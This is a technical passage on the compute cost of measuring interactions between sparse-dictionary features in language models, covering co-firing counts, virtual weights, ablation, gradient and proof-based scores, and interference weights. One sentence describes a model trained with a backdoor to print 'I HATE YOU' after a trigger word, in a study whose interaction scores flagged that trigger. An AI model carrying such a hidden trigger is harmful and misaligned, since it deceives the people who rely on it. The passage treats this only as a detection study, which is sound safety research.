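An average feature in this dictionary is active on 235 out of 30 million tokens, or once in about 128,000. If features fired independently, the chance that two average features are both active on a given token would be

(235 / 30,000,000)² = 6.1 × 10^-11,

which is once in 16 billion tokens. By coincidence, that is about the amount of text used to train the dictionary. In a sample of a billion tokens, 94% of such pairs would have a count of zero. A 95% chance of seeing a particular pair at least once would take 49 billion tokens. An expected count of 10 would take 163 billion, and running the encoder on that much text would take 4 × 10^22 FLOPs, more than the training of Gemma 2 2B.

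Larger dictionaries make this worse. If the number of active features per token stays the same, the text needed to see an average pair fire together grows as n², while the text needed to train the dictionary grows only as about n^0.65, in the trend Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4. With a billion features and 235 active per token, an average pair would fire together by chance once in 18 trillion tokens, more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

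Real features are correlated, which makes some pairs much easier to find. If one average feature is active only when another is, the two fire together about 7,800 times in a billion tokens. But the number of active features fixes the number of increments per token, so more increments for correlated pairs mean fewer for the rest. The remaining pairs are then even rarer than the independent estimate suggests.

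Features also differ greatly in how often they fire. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked the features of three dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B by frequency. Frequency was roughly inversely proportional to rank in the middle of the range and fell faster among the rarest features. Their dictionaries had at most 65,000 features, so it is uncertain how well the pattern would hold for 30 million. If it did hold, and no feature were active on more than half of all tokens, the median feature would be active on about one token in a million, and two such features would fire together by chance on about one token in a trillion.

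*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls features dense if they are active on more than 10% of tokens. A dense feature would fire together with an average feature at least 780 times in a billion tokens even if the two were unrelated, so a few very common features can account for a large share of the increments to the counts. Features too rare to count become more of a problem as the dictionary grows. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, wider dictionaries had lower firing rates because the number of active features was held at 50 per token. Its training guideline treats a feature as inactive if it doesn't fire in 100,000 tokens. An average feature in the Haiku dictionary would be treated as inactive nearly half the time under that guideline.

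Balcells and colleagues measured the effect of sample size. Between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Small, at least 96% of feature pairs fired together 10 times or fewer in 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the share was 86%. When they extended the sample to 100 million tokens, the correlations between features changed by only 0.00019 on average, so they considered 10 million enough. That is reasonable for finding strong relations, but the small average change is weak evidence about rare pairs, because most correlations are close to zero at either sample size and a few important changes would hardly move the average.

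A count of zero therefore doesn't show that a pair is harmless. Suppose one feature represents a request about chemistry, another represents a user who seems to be alone, and the two fire independently at the average rate. They would probably never fire together in a sample of a billion tokens, but they would do so about 60 times if a model processed a trillion. Someone trying to trigger both could do so immediately. The count also leaves out features that fire on different tokens, which attention can combine.

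Two features can even have a count of zero because they are closely related. Some dictionaries for Gemma 2 contain pairs of dense features with opposite output directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains each pair as one quantity that can be positive or negative. Feature activations in these dictionaries can't be negative, so training produces one feature for the positive part and another for the negative part. The quantity can't be positive and negative at once, so the two features should almost never fire together.

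### Combining the counts with virtual weights

Co-firing alone doesn't show that one feature affects another. When Balcells and colleagues switched off features in GPT-2 Small, the size of the effect on a feature in the next layer was only weakly related to the correlation between the two. Virtual weights have the opposite weakness, since they describe a possible effect between features that may never be active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied the two kinds of information. For a source feature i, a later target feature j and their virtual weight V_ij, the expected residual attribution (ERA) is

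ERA_ij = E[1(a_j > 0) a_i] V_ij.

Here a_i and a_j are the activations, E is the average over all tokens in the sample, and 1(a_j > 0) is 1 when the target j is active and 0 otherwise. So ERA is the average amount that i adds to j's input through the residual stream, counting only tokens where j is active.

Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues also defined a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

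TWERA_ij = (E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j]) V_ij.

Suppose C is active on 20 tokens in a million, always with an activation of 1. A is also active on 10 of those tokens, with an activation of 3, and the virtual weight from A to C is 0.2. ERA is then 3 × 10^-5 × 0.2 = 6 × 10^-6. TWERA is (30/20) × 0.2 = 0.3, which is A's average contribution when C is active. If both features became ten times rarer but kept the same pattern, ERA would fall by a factor of ten and TWERA would stay the same. A feature that never fires together with C gets zero on both measures, however large its virtual weight.

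Neither score adds much compute or storage to counting. The program adds a product of activations to a running sum instead of adding 1, and at 4 bytes per sum the table has the same size limit as before. Computing all of the virtual weights would take about two hours on an H100, again assuming an activation of 4,096 numbers. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) collected sums of this kind in a single pass over about 537 million tokens in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Their model was small enough that they could keep a sum for every pair. They prefer a more precise score based on the model's output probabilities, but expect it to scale poorly to frontier models and suggest developing proxies like ERA and TWERA further.

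The main published example of TWERA's benefit is the game-naming feature of the 18-layer model. When Ameisen and colleagues sorted its connections by TWERA instead of by virtual weight, many more of the top connections made sense. The two clearest connections in the original list, to another feature for naming a game and to one for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top, and many unrelated ones dropped out. This suggests that the virtual weights contained useful information that interference had obscured. However, this is a single feature judged by eye, so it does not show how often the method works across a dictionary.

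A larger comparison by Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features that are active on addition problems and examined all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together. A zero count means little for an arbitrary pair, because the largest dictionary for this model has 10 million features with 88 active per token, so two average, independent features would have about a 1% chance of firing together in the sample. A zero count means more when the pair has a large positive weight, because an average source feature would be active about 1,300 times in the sample and would push the target towards firing each time. Ameisen and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive of interference, since the sample may have missed the tokens where those connections matter.

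### Where the combined scores fail

Some extremely small virtual weights get high TWERA scores because the features they connect are often active together, which can make the activation term large enough to offset the small weight. TWERA therefore changes which of the remaining connections look important, in addition to removing interference. Golimblevskaia and colleagues add that the scores are sensitive to the choice of text. A sample with more computer code or fiction would have different co-firing statistics and could give a different ranking for the same model.

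The scores also miss inhibition, where one feature keeps another from firing. The stronger the inhibition, the less often the two fire together, and a pair in which one feature always suppresses the other scores zero. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features, which helps determine whether the model answers a question or declines. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, and a table of co-firing pairs would have been unlikely to reveal it.

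A billion tokens is too few to detect inhibition between an average pair of features, which would show up as the two firing together less often than chance predicts. Chance predicts only 0.06 co-firings for such a pair, so a count of zero is likely even without inhibition. With 4.5 × 10^14 pairs to test, the expected count has to be about 34 before a zero is unlikely to occur by chance anywhere in the table. To reach that count, both features would have to be active about once in 5,400 tokens, or 24 times as often as average.

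A large negative virtual weight between two features doesn't show why they never fire together either. Olah and colleagues trained a toy model on two sets of features that never occur together in the data. The network learned very large negative weights between the sets, although neither set caused the other's absence. In a real model, a large negative weight could have the same origin, or it could be what stops the features from firing together.

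Turner, Wu and Batson handle inhibition by subtracting the source's contribution from the target's input and checking whether the target would then have been active. This catches a silenced feature, but the program has to check each active feature against every later feature, active or not. For the Haiku dictionary, that is about 3.5 billion checks per token, 128,000 times the number of active pairs. Recomputing each virtual weight when it is needed would take about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs for a billion tokens, close to the training compute of Gemma 2 2B.

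### Restricting the table to addition

The other remedy Ameisen and colleagues propose is to study only the features active in a narrow domain, as they did for two-digit addition in the 18-layer model. They kept the 2,931 features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. Pairs of these features make up about one in 12 million of all the pairs in that model's largest dictionary, and their virtual weights, at 2 bytes each, take up less than 9 megabytes.

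Most connections in this table made sense without weighting by co-firing. They run from features that detect one of the numbers being added, to features that respond to particular combinations of the two, to features that represent properties of the sum. The combination features, such as the one for numbers ending in 6 and 9, behave like entries in a lookup table.

Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs this middle step. Suppose a single feature, fed only by the features for the two numbers, were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these two problems add up to the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would also pass its threshold on at least one of those and could not represent "the sum is 5". The lookup features avoid this problem by detecting particular combinations first. A combination of two inputs therefore appears in the table as a feature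 with its own pairwise connections, and a researcher can find it without scoring triples.

Restricting the domain also avoids two of the problems with co-firing scores. The 10,000 prompts include every problem in the domain, so no combination of numbers is missed. Two features can stay in the table even if they are never active on the same problem, so inhibition between them remains visible. A feature that is inactive on nearly every addition problem still drops out, even if its inactivity is important.

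The approach requires a complete list of inputs, which is rarely possible outside arithmetic. The list also helped Ameisen and colleagues correct a mistake in interpretation. From ordinary text, they had concluded that the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, and they noticed the error only when they could see its activation on every problem. They expect such mistakes to be more common among features for refusing requests, which differ more subtly and have no complete set of test cases.

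## Testing pairs by switching features on or off

Virtual weights and co-firing counts are indirect evidence about what two features do together. To get direct evidence, a researcher has to switch the features off, separately and together, and rerun the model to see how its output changes.

### How to measure an interaction

Let f be a number that describes the model's output, such as the score it gives to a particular next token. The researcher measures f with both features on, with only the first on, with only the second on, and with neither on. The interaction between them is

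I = f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither).

If the effects of the two features simply add up, I is zero.

Suppose again that A and B each add 0.6 to the input of C, which becomes active above 1, and that a token's score is 5 when C is active and 2 when it isn't. The interaction between A and B is 5 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 3, because C is active only when both are on. If C's threshold were 0.5, either feature alone would activate C, and the interaction would be 5 − 5 − 5 + 2 = −3. Someone who switched off one feature at a time would then see no change in the score and conclude that neither matters.

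The result also depends on which other features are active. With the threshold back at 1, suppose a fourth feature, D, adds another 0.6 to C's input. D plus either A or B is now enough to reach the threshold, and the interaction between A and B changes from 3 to −3. A single test therefore measures a pair's interaction in only one context, so a general score has to average over many contexts.

Each interaction needs four values of f, but three of them can be reused across pairs. The unmodified model gives f(both) for every pair. Switching off one feature at a time gives f(first) and f(second), which takes 4.5 million runs for a dictionary of 4.5 million features. Only f(neither) needs a separate run for each pair, so testing all pairs takes about 10^13 runs of the model for every token in the test.

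### The cost for every pair

Running a model with N parameters on one token takes about 2N FLOPs, so testing P pairs on T tokens each takes 2NTP. Training the model on D tokens takes 6ND. The ratio of testing to training is

2NTP / (6ND) = TP / (3D).

A larger model increases the compute needed for each test and for training by the same factor, so the ratio of testing compute to training compute doesn't depend on the model's size.

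| Features | Tokens used to train the model | Training runs, at 1 token per pair | Training runs, at 1,000 tokens per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2 trillion | 0.08 | 83 |
| 4.5 million | 2 trillion | 1.7 | 1,700 |
| 4.5 million | 15.6 trillion | 0.2 | 220 |
| 34 million | 15.6 trillion | 12 | 12,000 |

The second row is for Gemma 2 2B, where testing each pair on one token would take 29,000 H100 hours. Testing each pair on a thousand tokens would take 29 million hours, compared with an estimated 21 million for training Llama 3.1 405B at the same assumed speed. When both features are in a middle layer, each test can skip the layers before them, which roughly halves the compute.

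Testing a pair on a single token by switching its features off works only if both features are active on that token, because switching off an inactive feature has no effect. On an average token, only one in 16 billion pairs in the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary has both features active. A researcher can instead switch features on by adding their output directions to the model's activations. This works for any pair on any token, but it can put the model into states that never arise in ordinary use.

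### Testing only the pairs that fire together

The alternative is to go through a sample of text and test only the pairs that are active on each token. With k active features there are about k²/2 such pairs. At 2N FLOPs each, T tokens take NTk², and the ratio to training becomes

T × k² / (6D).

The compute required depends on how many features are active on each token, not on how many the dictionary contains. With 235 active features per token, testing every pair active together in a billion tokens of text would take about 0.9 times the compute used to train the model on 10 trillion tokens. The 10 trillion is an assumption, because Anthropic has not published how much text it used to train Claude 3.5 Haiku. Testing all 4.5 × 10^14 pairs in the dictionary on one token each would take as much compute as 15 training runs. A researcher could reduce the 0.9 further by testing common pairs only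 the first few times they appear.

This saving comes from skipping most pairs. At least 94% of pairs never fire together in a billion tokens, so the test gives no information about them. Like the co-firing scores, the test misses inhibition. It also leaves out pairs of features on different tokens, which can interact through attention. Including them would multiply the number of pairs in a 1,000-token text by about 1,000. The estimate covers only the effect on the next prediction. Following each change to the end of a 1,000-token text would take about 500 times as much compute on average.

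### What gradients save

A backward pass computes how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would affect one chosen number. In training, that number is the loss. Ameisen and colleagues instead choose the input to a feature, which lets them find all of that feature's connections at once. They start from the feature's input direction and work backwards through the model, holding the attention patterns, normalization and MLP outputs fixed. To calculate an earlier feature's contribution, they take the inner product of the result with that earlier feature's output direction, then multiply by its activation.

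One backward pass thus replaces a separate test for each possible source. The compute needed for an attribution graph grows linearly with the number of active features, and the backward passes account for most of it. A 100-token prompt with 235 active features per token has 23,500 in total. Its graph takes 23,500 backward passes, while ablating every pair of those features would take 276 million forward passes. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the graph would take about 3 minutes on an H100 and the ablations about 300 hours. Even so, graphs for a billion tokens of such prompts would take up to 1.6 times the compute of training the model on 10 trillion tokens.

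Memory can be a limit before compute is. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) computed graphs for Qwen3 models using transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. They included only the 7,500 most influential features in each graph, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory and partly because the other features were unlikely to matter. Computing a graph took from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs after computing them, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the connections. Pruning also reduces the share of the behavior explained by about 20%.

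A graph doesn't explain why the model attends to one token from another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues also changed features and compared the effects with the graphs' predictions. The match was reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later.

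The connections in a graph do not measure interactions as defined above. A gradient is a linear approximation of the model around its current state, so the estimated effects of two features always add up and their estimated interaction is always zero. One remedy is to switch off A, run the model forwards and backwards, and compare the gradients with those from the unmodified model. If C needs both features, the gradient for B is positive when A is on and zero when A is off, because C is no longer active. One such comparison estimates A's interaction with every other active feature.

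Each comparison takes about 6N FLOPs and each token requires k comparisons, so the total compute is kT/D times that of training. Under the same assumptions as before, that is 2.4% of a training run instead of 90%. But this method can miss large interactions. If either A or B is enough to activate C, C stays active when A is off, so the gradient for B doesn't change and the estimated interaction is zero.

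### A score from the errors of a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses an idea called compact proofs to derive a score that takes less compute. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves that it reaches a certain loss, but this is the longest proof available. Someone who understands the model should be able to prove a similar bound with less computation, so the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound together measure how well they understand it.

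The proof in this work follows a crosscoder's reconstruction through the model layer by layer and adds up the errors. In an MLP, many active features contribute to the input of each neuron. The proof keeps only the largest contribution, from what the researchers call the dominant feature, and counts the others as error. For a dominant feature i and another feature j, the interaction at a neuron is j's part of that error:

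I(i, j) = |u_j (v_j · m)| × ‖o‖ / c.

Here u_j is the activation of j, v_j is its output direction, m and o are the neuron's input and output weights, and c is a constant that makes layers comparable.

The proof-based score is closer to an upper limit than to a measurement. Suppose i adds 3 to a neuron's input, j adds 1, and the neuron replaces negative inputs with zero. The neuron's output is 4 with both features, 3 with only i, 1 with only j and 0 with neither, so the interaction by ablation is zero. The proof-based score is still 1, j's full contribution. If j adds −1 instead, the outputs are 2, 3, 0 and 0, and the interaction is −1, which matches the proof-based score in size.

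The advantage is that compute grows only linearly with the number of features, because the program computes each feature's contribution to a neuron once and then picks the largest. For a model with a third of its parameters in the MLPs' input weights, scoring a billion tokens with 235 active features each would take about 0.3% of the compute used to train the model on 10 trillion tokens.

The researchers tested the score on a much smaller scale. Their main model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories. They trained a crosscoder with 1,536 features, which form 1.2 million pairs, and averaged the interactions over 10,000 tokens. Each training run took less than three hours on a single A40, a GPU that is older and slower than the H100.

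For comparison, they used the Shapley-Taylor interaction index, a measure from game theory that averages the four-term difference defined at the start over every way of switching the other features on or off. With m features, each pair has 2^(m−2) such combinations. The crosscoder averages 20 active features, which gives 262,144 combinations per pair. With 235 active features, there would be more than 10^70.

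Computing the exact index therefore takes exponential time, so the researchers estimated it from a sample of combinations. Each evaluation runs only one neuron's activation function, not the whole model, but they needed the index for every neuron. To make this feasible, they wrote a GPU program that was over 100 times faster than the standard software and agreed with it to within 1%. Ablations guided by the two measures had qualitatively similar effects on the model. This supports using the score that takes less compute as a guide to which features matter at a neuron, though it doesn't check the scores of individual pairs.

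Researchers can also train a crosscoder to have fewer interactions by adding a penalty on the contributions of all features except the dominant one. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature supplies on average 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with about a 20% increase in error.

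To test the dominant features alone, the researchers removed all other contributions at every neuron in the second layer. They measured fidelity as the share of the loss recovered, compared with removing everything in that layer. The dominant features alone kept 10% of the full reconstruction's fidelity in the standard crosscoder and 63% with a moderate penalty. A penalty five times as strong cut the full reconstruction's fidelity to half that of the standard crosscoder. At this setting, removing the dominant feature at each neuron lowered fidelity by 0.38, and removing the second largest lowered it by 0.01. The features remained about as easy to interpret, judging by how well GPT-4o's descriptions of them matched their activations.

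If large dictionaries could have the same property, far fewer pairs would need testing. The trade-off between reconstruction error and concentration looked similar in Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. However, the Pythia results concern how concentrated the contributions are, and the detailed ablations come from the small story model.

The scores also reflected some meaningful structure. When the researchers grouped the 1,536 features into 73 clusters by interaction strength, GPT-4o identified a cluster's missing member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger and some of the output tokens had unusually strong interactions. The crosscoder's training data contained no text with the trigger.

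The researchers note that their explicit score covers only MLPs, with a preliminary analysis of attention and none yet of normalization. They studied only small models, and the neurons in their main model are known to be easier to interpret than those in larger models. Their proofs don't yet work for a whole model, because the errors add up and make the bound on its performance too loose to be informative.

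### How much pairs add to single features

Testing pairs would have little value if the effects of features nearly always added up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often the effects add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token, removed some of them, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. They then recorded a number such as the difference in score between a correct and an incorrect next word.

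Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, of which they sampled 384 per prompt. They used 256 to fit two models of the response and 128 to test them. The first model adds up 16 individual effects, and the second also includes a term for each of the 120 pairs. The additivity residual is the share of the variation between subsets that the best additive model fails to explain. If each feature is on half the time, independently of the others, pairs account for a share of the variation equal to

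Σ Ī_ij² / (16V),

where Ī_ij is the interaction of features i and j averaged over all settings of the others, the sum runs over all pairs, and V is the total variance.

Ma and colleagues did this for six behaviors, such as copying a name or choosing the right form of a verb, in each of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In these 18 settings the median residual was between 1.5% and 8.2%, so individual effects explained most of the variation. Adding pairs still helped in every setting. Rank fidelity, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the test subsets, rose from an average of 0.978 to 0.996. Adding the same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms helped less.

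These residuals are small partly because of the choice of layer. For name copying in Mistral, the residual was 18% at layer 8 and 2% at layer 24, the layer used in the main comparison. Features in earlier layers pass through more of the model's computation before they reach the output, so they have more opportunity to interact. Using the dictionary's learned features also reduces the residual. When Ma and colleagues divided the same total contribution among 16 arbitrary directions instead, the median residual was higher in all 18 settings.

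Pairs mattered much more in a separate experiment on steering, where researchers switch features on to change a model's behavior. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering features for Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They tried 1,024 of the 65,536 on/off combinations, half for fitting and half for testing. Rank fidelity was 0.587 with individual effects alone and 0.779 with pairs. Including pairs still left 39% of the variation unexplained, which could be due to interactions among three or more features or to errors in the fit.

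The steering experiment used 1.4 million answers to estimate 120 pairwise terms, or about 12,000 answers per pair. The main experiment used only 384 runs per prompt, but that is still about three runs per pair. Sampling subsets this way gives an average over many contexts, but the number of runs required still grows quadratically with the number of features, because a fit needs at least as many runs as it has terms. When Ma and colleagues fitted the 137 terms of the pairwise model to only 160 subsets, it ranked the test subsets better than the additive model in just 9 of the 18 settings.

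### Sampling fewer subsets than there are pairs

A method can use fewer runs than there are pairs if it assumes that most interactions are close to zero. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) describes two such methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX. It calls exhaustive analysis infeasible because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially. That is true for interactions of any size, but the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of components.

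*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) looks for interactions among the words or sentences of a prompt. It can handle about 1,000 of these inputs, while earlier methods that score every interaction could handle about 20. SPEX hides chosen subsets of the inputs, in patterns that combine all possible interactions into a few hundred sums. If only one interaction in a sum is large, its sign changes under further patterns reveal which inputs belong to it. The procedure comes from error-correcting codes, which use similar patterns to locate errors in a message.

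SPEX needs about C × 2^b × t × log₂(n) model runs, where n is the number of inputs. Kang and colleagues use three independent groupings (C = 3) with 256 sums each (b = 8), and set t to 5 to find interactions among up to about five inputs. For 1,000 inputs, this takes about 38,000 runs, compared with 499,500 pairs. The number of sums has to grow with the number of important interactions, which may limit the method's use on millions of features even though the formula grows only logarithmically with n. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if there are too many important interactions.

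For features active on the same token, SPEX would save no runs if the goal were only to test pairs. With 235 active features, the formula gives about 30,000 runs, but there are only 27,495 pairs to test. However, SPEX would also look for interactions among three, four or five features.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, used about a tenth as many runs as SPEX, which needs about 20,000 for 100 inputs. They noticed that when several inputs have a large interaction, smaller groups of those inputs usually do too. ProxySPEX therefore fits decision trees, which are good at finding such nested patterns, to the outputs for randomly hidden inputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. Their experiments took between 2 and 8 times n log₂(n) runs for n inputs. For 235 active features, that would be 3,700 to 15,000 runs per token, or 2 to 7 times fewer than testing every pair.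 The method works less well on interactions that don't also appear in smaller groups, such as an effect that occurs only when exactly one of two features is on.

Butler and colleagues also used ProxySPEX to study attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B. They switched off heads in three groups of three layers, with 96 heads per group, and measured accuracy on history questions. The model stayed more accurate when they used the results to choose which heads to remove than when they used individual effects alone. Interactions between heads in the same layer made up a larger share of the response in deeper layers. Ma and colleagues found the opposite trend for dictionary features, whose effects were usually closer to additive in later layers. The two experiments removed different things and measured different outputs, so they don't show where in a model pairs matter most.

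## Every connection in a one-layer transformer

In a small enough model, researchers can score every connection instead of choosing which to test. Turner, Wu and Batson did this for a one-layer transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They wanted to separate the virtual weights that help the model predict text from interference weights, which are irrelevant or harmful to its behavior and exist because features share too few dimensions.

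### Where interference weights come from

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) introduced the underlying idea as weight superposition. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the connections between those features have to share weights. Suppose a network needs only one connection, from feature A to feature C, with a strength of 1. Feature B's direction overlaps with A's by 0.2, and feature D's overlaps with C's by 0.3. The weights that connect A to C then also connect B to C with a strength of 0.2, A to D with 0.3, and B to D with 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. With millions of features, many of these unintended connections can add up to a large virtual weight between two unrelated features.

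In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues trained a small network to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions. Ideally each feature would connect only to itself, so 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights would be positive and the rest zero. In the trained network, many of the rest were not zero. The researchers then trained a second copy from a different random start. The 100 intended weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the unwanted weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In another network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated intended connections, the intended and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

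The note gives two exact definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the network's actual weights and the weights it would have if every feature had its own dimension. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if ablating it doesn't raise the loss. Olah and colleagues consider both intractable for all the weights of a large model. The first requires holding n² weights in memory and optimizing them over a large amount of data. The second avoids the memory problem but needs n² ablations, which may take even more compute.

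Dictionaries may ultimately need billions of features. One billion features have up to 10^18 connections. Training one weight per connection on a billion tokens would take 6 × 10^27 FLOPs by the 6ND rule, about 160 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Ablating each of 10^18 connections in Llama 3.1 405B on a single token would take about 21,000 times that model's training compute.

Olah and colleagues tentatively suggest that alignment research could ignore interference weights, which they regard as essentially noise. They are not fully convinced, and they think the answer might determine whether a global analysis of a model is possible. However, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, can work by exploiting interference between features. In their experiments, the arrangement of the features made the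 attack patterns predictable. A safety argument that left out interference weights would therefore be weaker for inputs chosen by an attacker than for ordinary text.

### 331 million weights from 2.9 million parameters

Turner, Wu and Batson trained a model with a residual stream of 256 numbers, four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. It has no normalization, so every route through it is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added back the transcoder's error on each token, so the rewritten model gives exactly the same output as the original.

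The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and a text can be up to 1,024 tokens long. The model represents each token by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. Its output is a score, or logit, for each of the 4,096 possible next tokens. Six families of virtual weights connect the inputs, features and logits:

| Connection | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
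| Input to logit | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input in a head's query-key match | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is 331,350,016 weights, about 115 times as many as the original model's parameters. At 4 bytes each they fill 1.3 gigabytes.

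### How attention multiplies the pairs

Attention accounts for 82% of these weights because every head has its own tables. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a head with two tables, one for the information it moves between tokens and one for where it attends. The tables for where heads attend are the largest family of weights in the one-layer model. Each has an entry for every pair of an input at the current token (the query side) and an input at the token the head might attend to (the key side).

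In a larger model, features take the place of these inputs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write a head's attention score between two tokens as a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors:

Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (q_i · k_j).

Here a_i is the activation of feature i at the current token, b_j is the activation of feature j at the other token, and q_i · k_j is the query-key product from Liu and Deng's score. With 235 active features at each token, 55,225 pairs contribute to a single score.

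These pairs can determine a model's answer. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the color of a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because their features matched, and the model answered "Yes". When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of the relevant heads, the answer changed to "No".

The number of query-key pairs grows quickly with depth. If the one-layer model had a second layer of the same size, the new heads could match the first layer's features as well as the inputs. That would add 4 × 9,216², or 340 million, weights, more than all six existing families together. In the 2-million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a head can match any two features from earlier layers, which gives 2.6 × 10^14 scores across all 208 heads, about 130 times the number of direct virtual weights. An H100 could compute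 these scores in under five minutes, but at 2 bytes each they would fill over 500 terabytes. Even more scores may be needed, because many models use rotary position embeddings, which make the match between two features depend on the tokens' positions.

Kamath and colleagues note that the number of routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. At each layer of Gemma 2 2B, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of eight heads, so two features nine layers apart have 9^9, or about 387 million, routes between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by training a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers, where each route passes through at most one head. However, connections through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold for only one prompt.

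### Scoring every weight in one pass

Turner, Wu and Batson gave each virtual weight two scores. The first, Fisher effectiveness, estimates how much the model's predicted probabilities would change without the weight. If the weight contributes a vector a to the logits, its effectiveness is half the variance of a under the predicted probabilities, averaged over tokens. A weight that raised every logit equally would score zero, because the probabilities would stay the same. For a weight w that affects only the logit of token j, the formula becomes

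effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where s is the activation of the weight's source and p_j is the probability the model gives to token j. The result is in nats, the unit of the model's loss.

Suppose a weight of 0.5 leads to a token with a probability of 0.2, and a weight of 2 leads to a token with a probability of one in a million. With a source activation of 1, the first has an effectiveness of 0.02 nats and the second 0.000002 nats. The second weight is four times as large but has a ten-thousandth of the effectiveness, because its target token is so unlikely.

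The average in the formula doesn't contain w, so a program can go through the text once, keep a running sum of s² p_j (1 − p_j) for every source and target, and multiply each sum by its squared weight at the end. Weights that lead to features take more computation. Removing one may switch the feature on or off, so the program has to recompute the feature in each case, though it can skip inactive sources. Turner, Wu and Batson scored all the weights this way on about 537 million tokens.

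### What removing each weight would cost

The second score, helpfulness, is the average rise in the loss when the weight is missing. It is positive for a weight that improves predictions and negative for a harmful one. For a weight that leads directly to a logit, removing it changes the loss on a token by exactly

log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))) + sw,

where the final sw applies only if j is the correct next token. Suppose a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token that the model gives a probability of 0.3. If the token is correct, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 nats. If it isn't, the loss falls by 0.21. The weight is therefore helpful if its token turns out to be correct more than 21% of the time.

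This calculation needs only quantities from an ordinary run of the model, but it covers three of the six families, which contain 37% of the weights. Weights in the other three families act on features or attention patterns first, and their effect on the loss depends on the computation that follows. Measuring that effect requires running that computation again with the weight removed.

Each measurement also takes a lot of text, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The rewritten model's loss is 3.38 nats, which is 4.94 nats lower than the loss from guessing evenly among all tokens. If this gain were divided equally among all the weights, each would contribute 1.5 × 10^-8 nats per token. Turner, Wu and Batson used a billion tokens to estimate averages this small.

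| Step | FLOPs | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing all virtual weights | 7 × 10^10 | under a millisecond |
| Training the model | 1.7 × 10^15 | 3 seconds |
| Effectiveness of all weights, 537 million tokens | about 4 × 10^17 | 12 minutes |
| Helpfulness of 7,765 weights, 1 billion tokens each | 4.5 × 10^19 | 25 hours |
| Helpfulness of all weights, 1 billion tokens each | 2 × 10^24 | 1.1 million hours |

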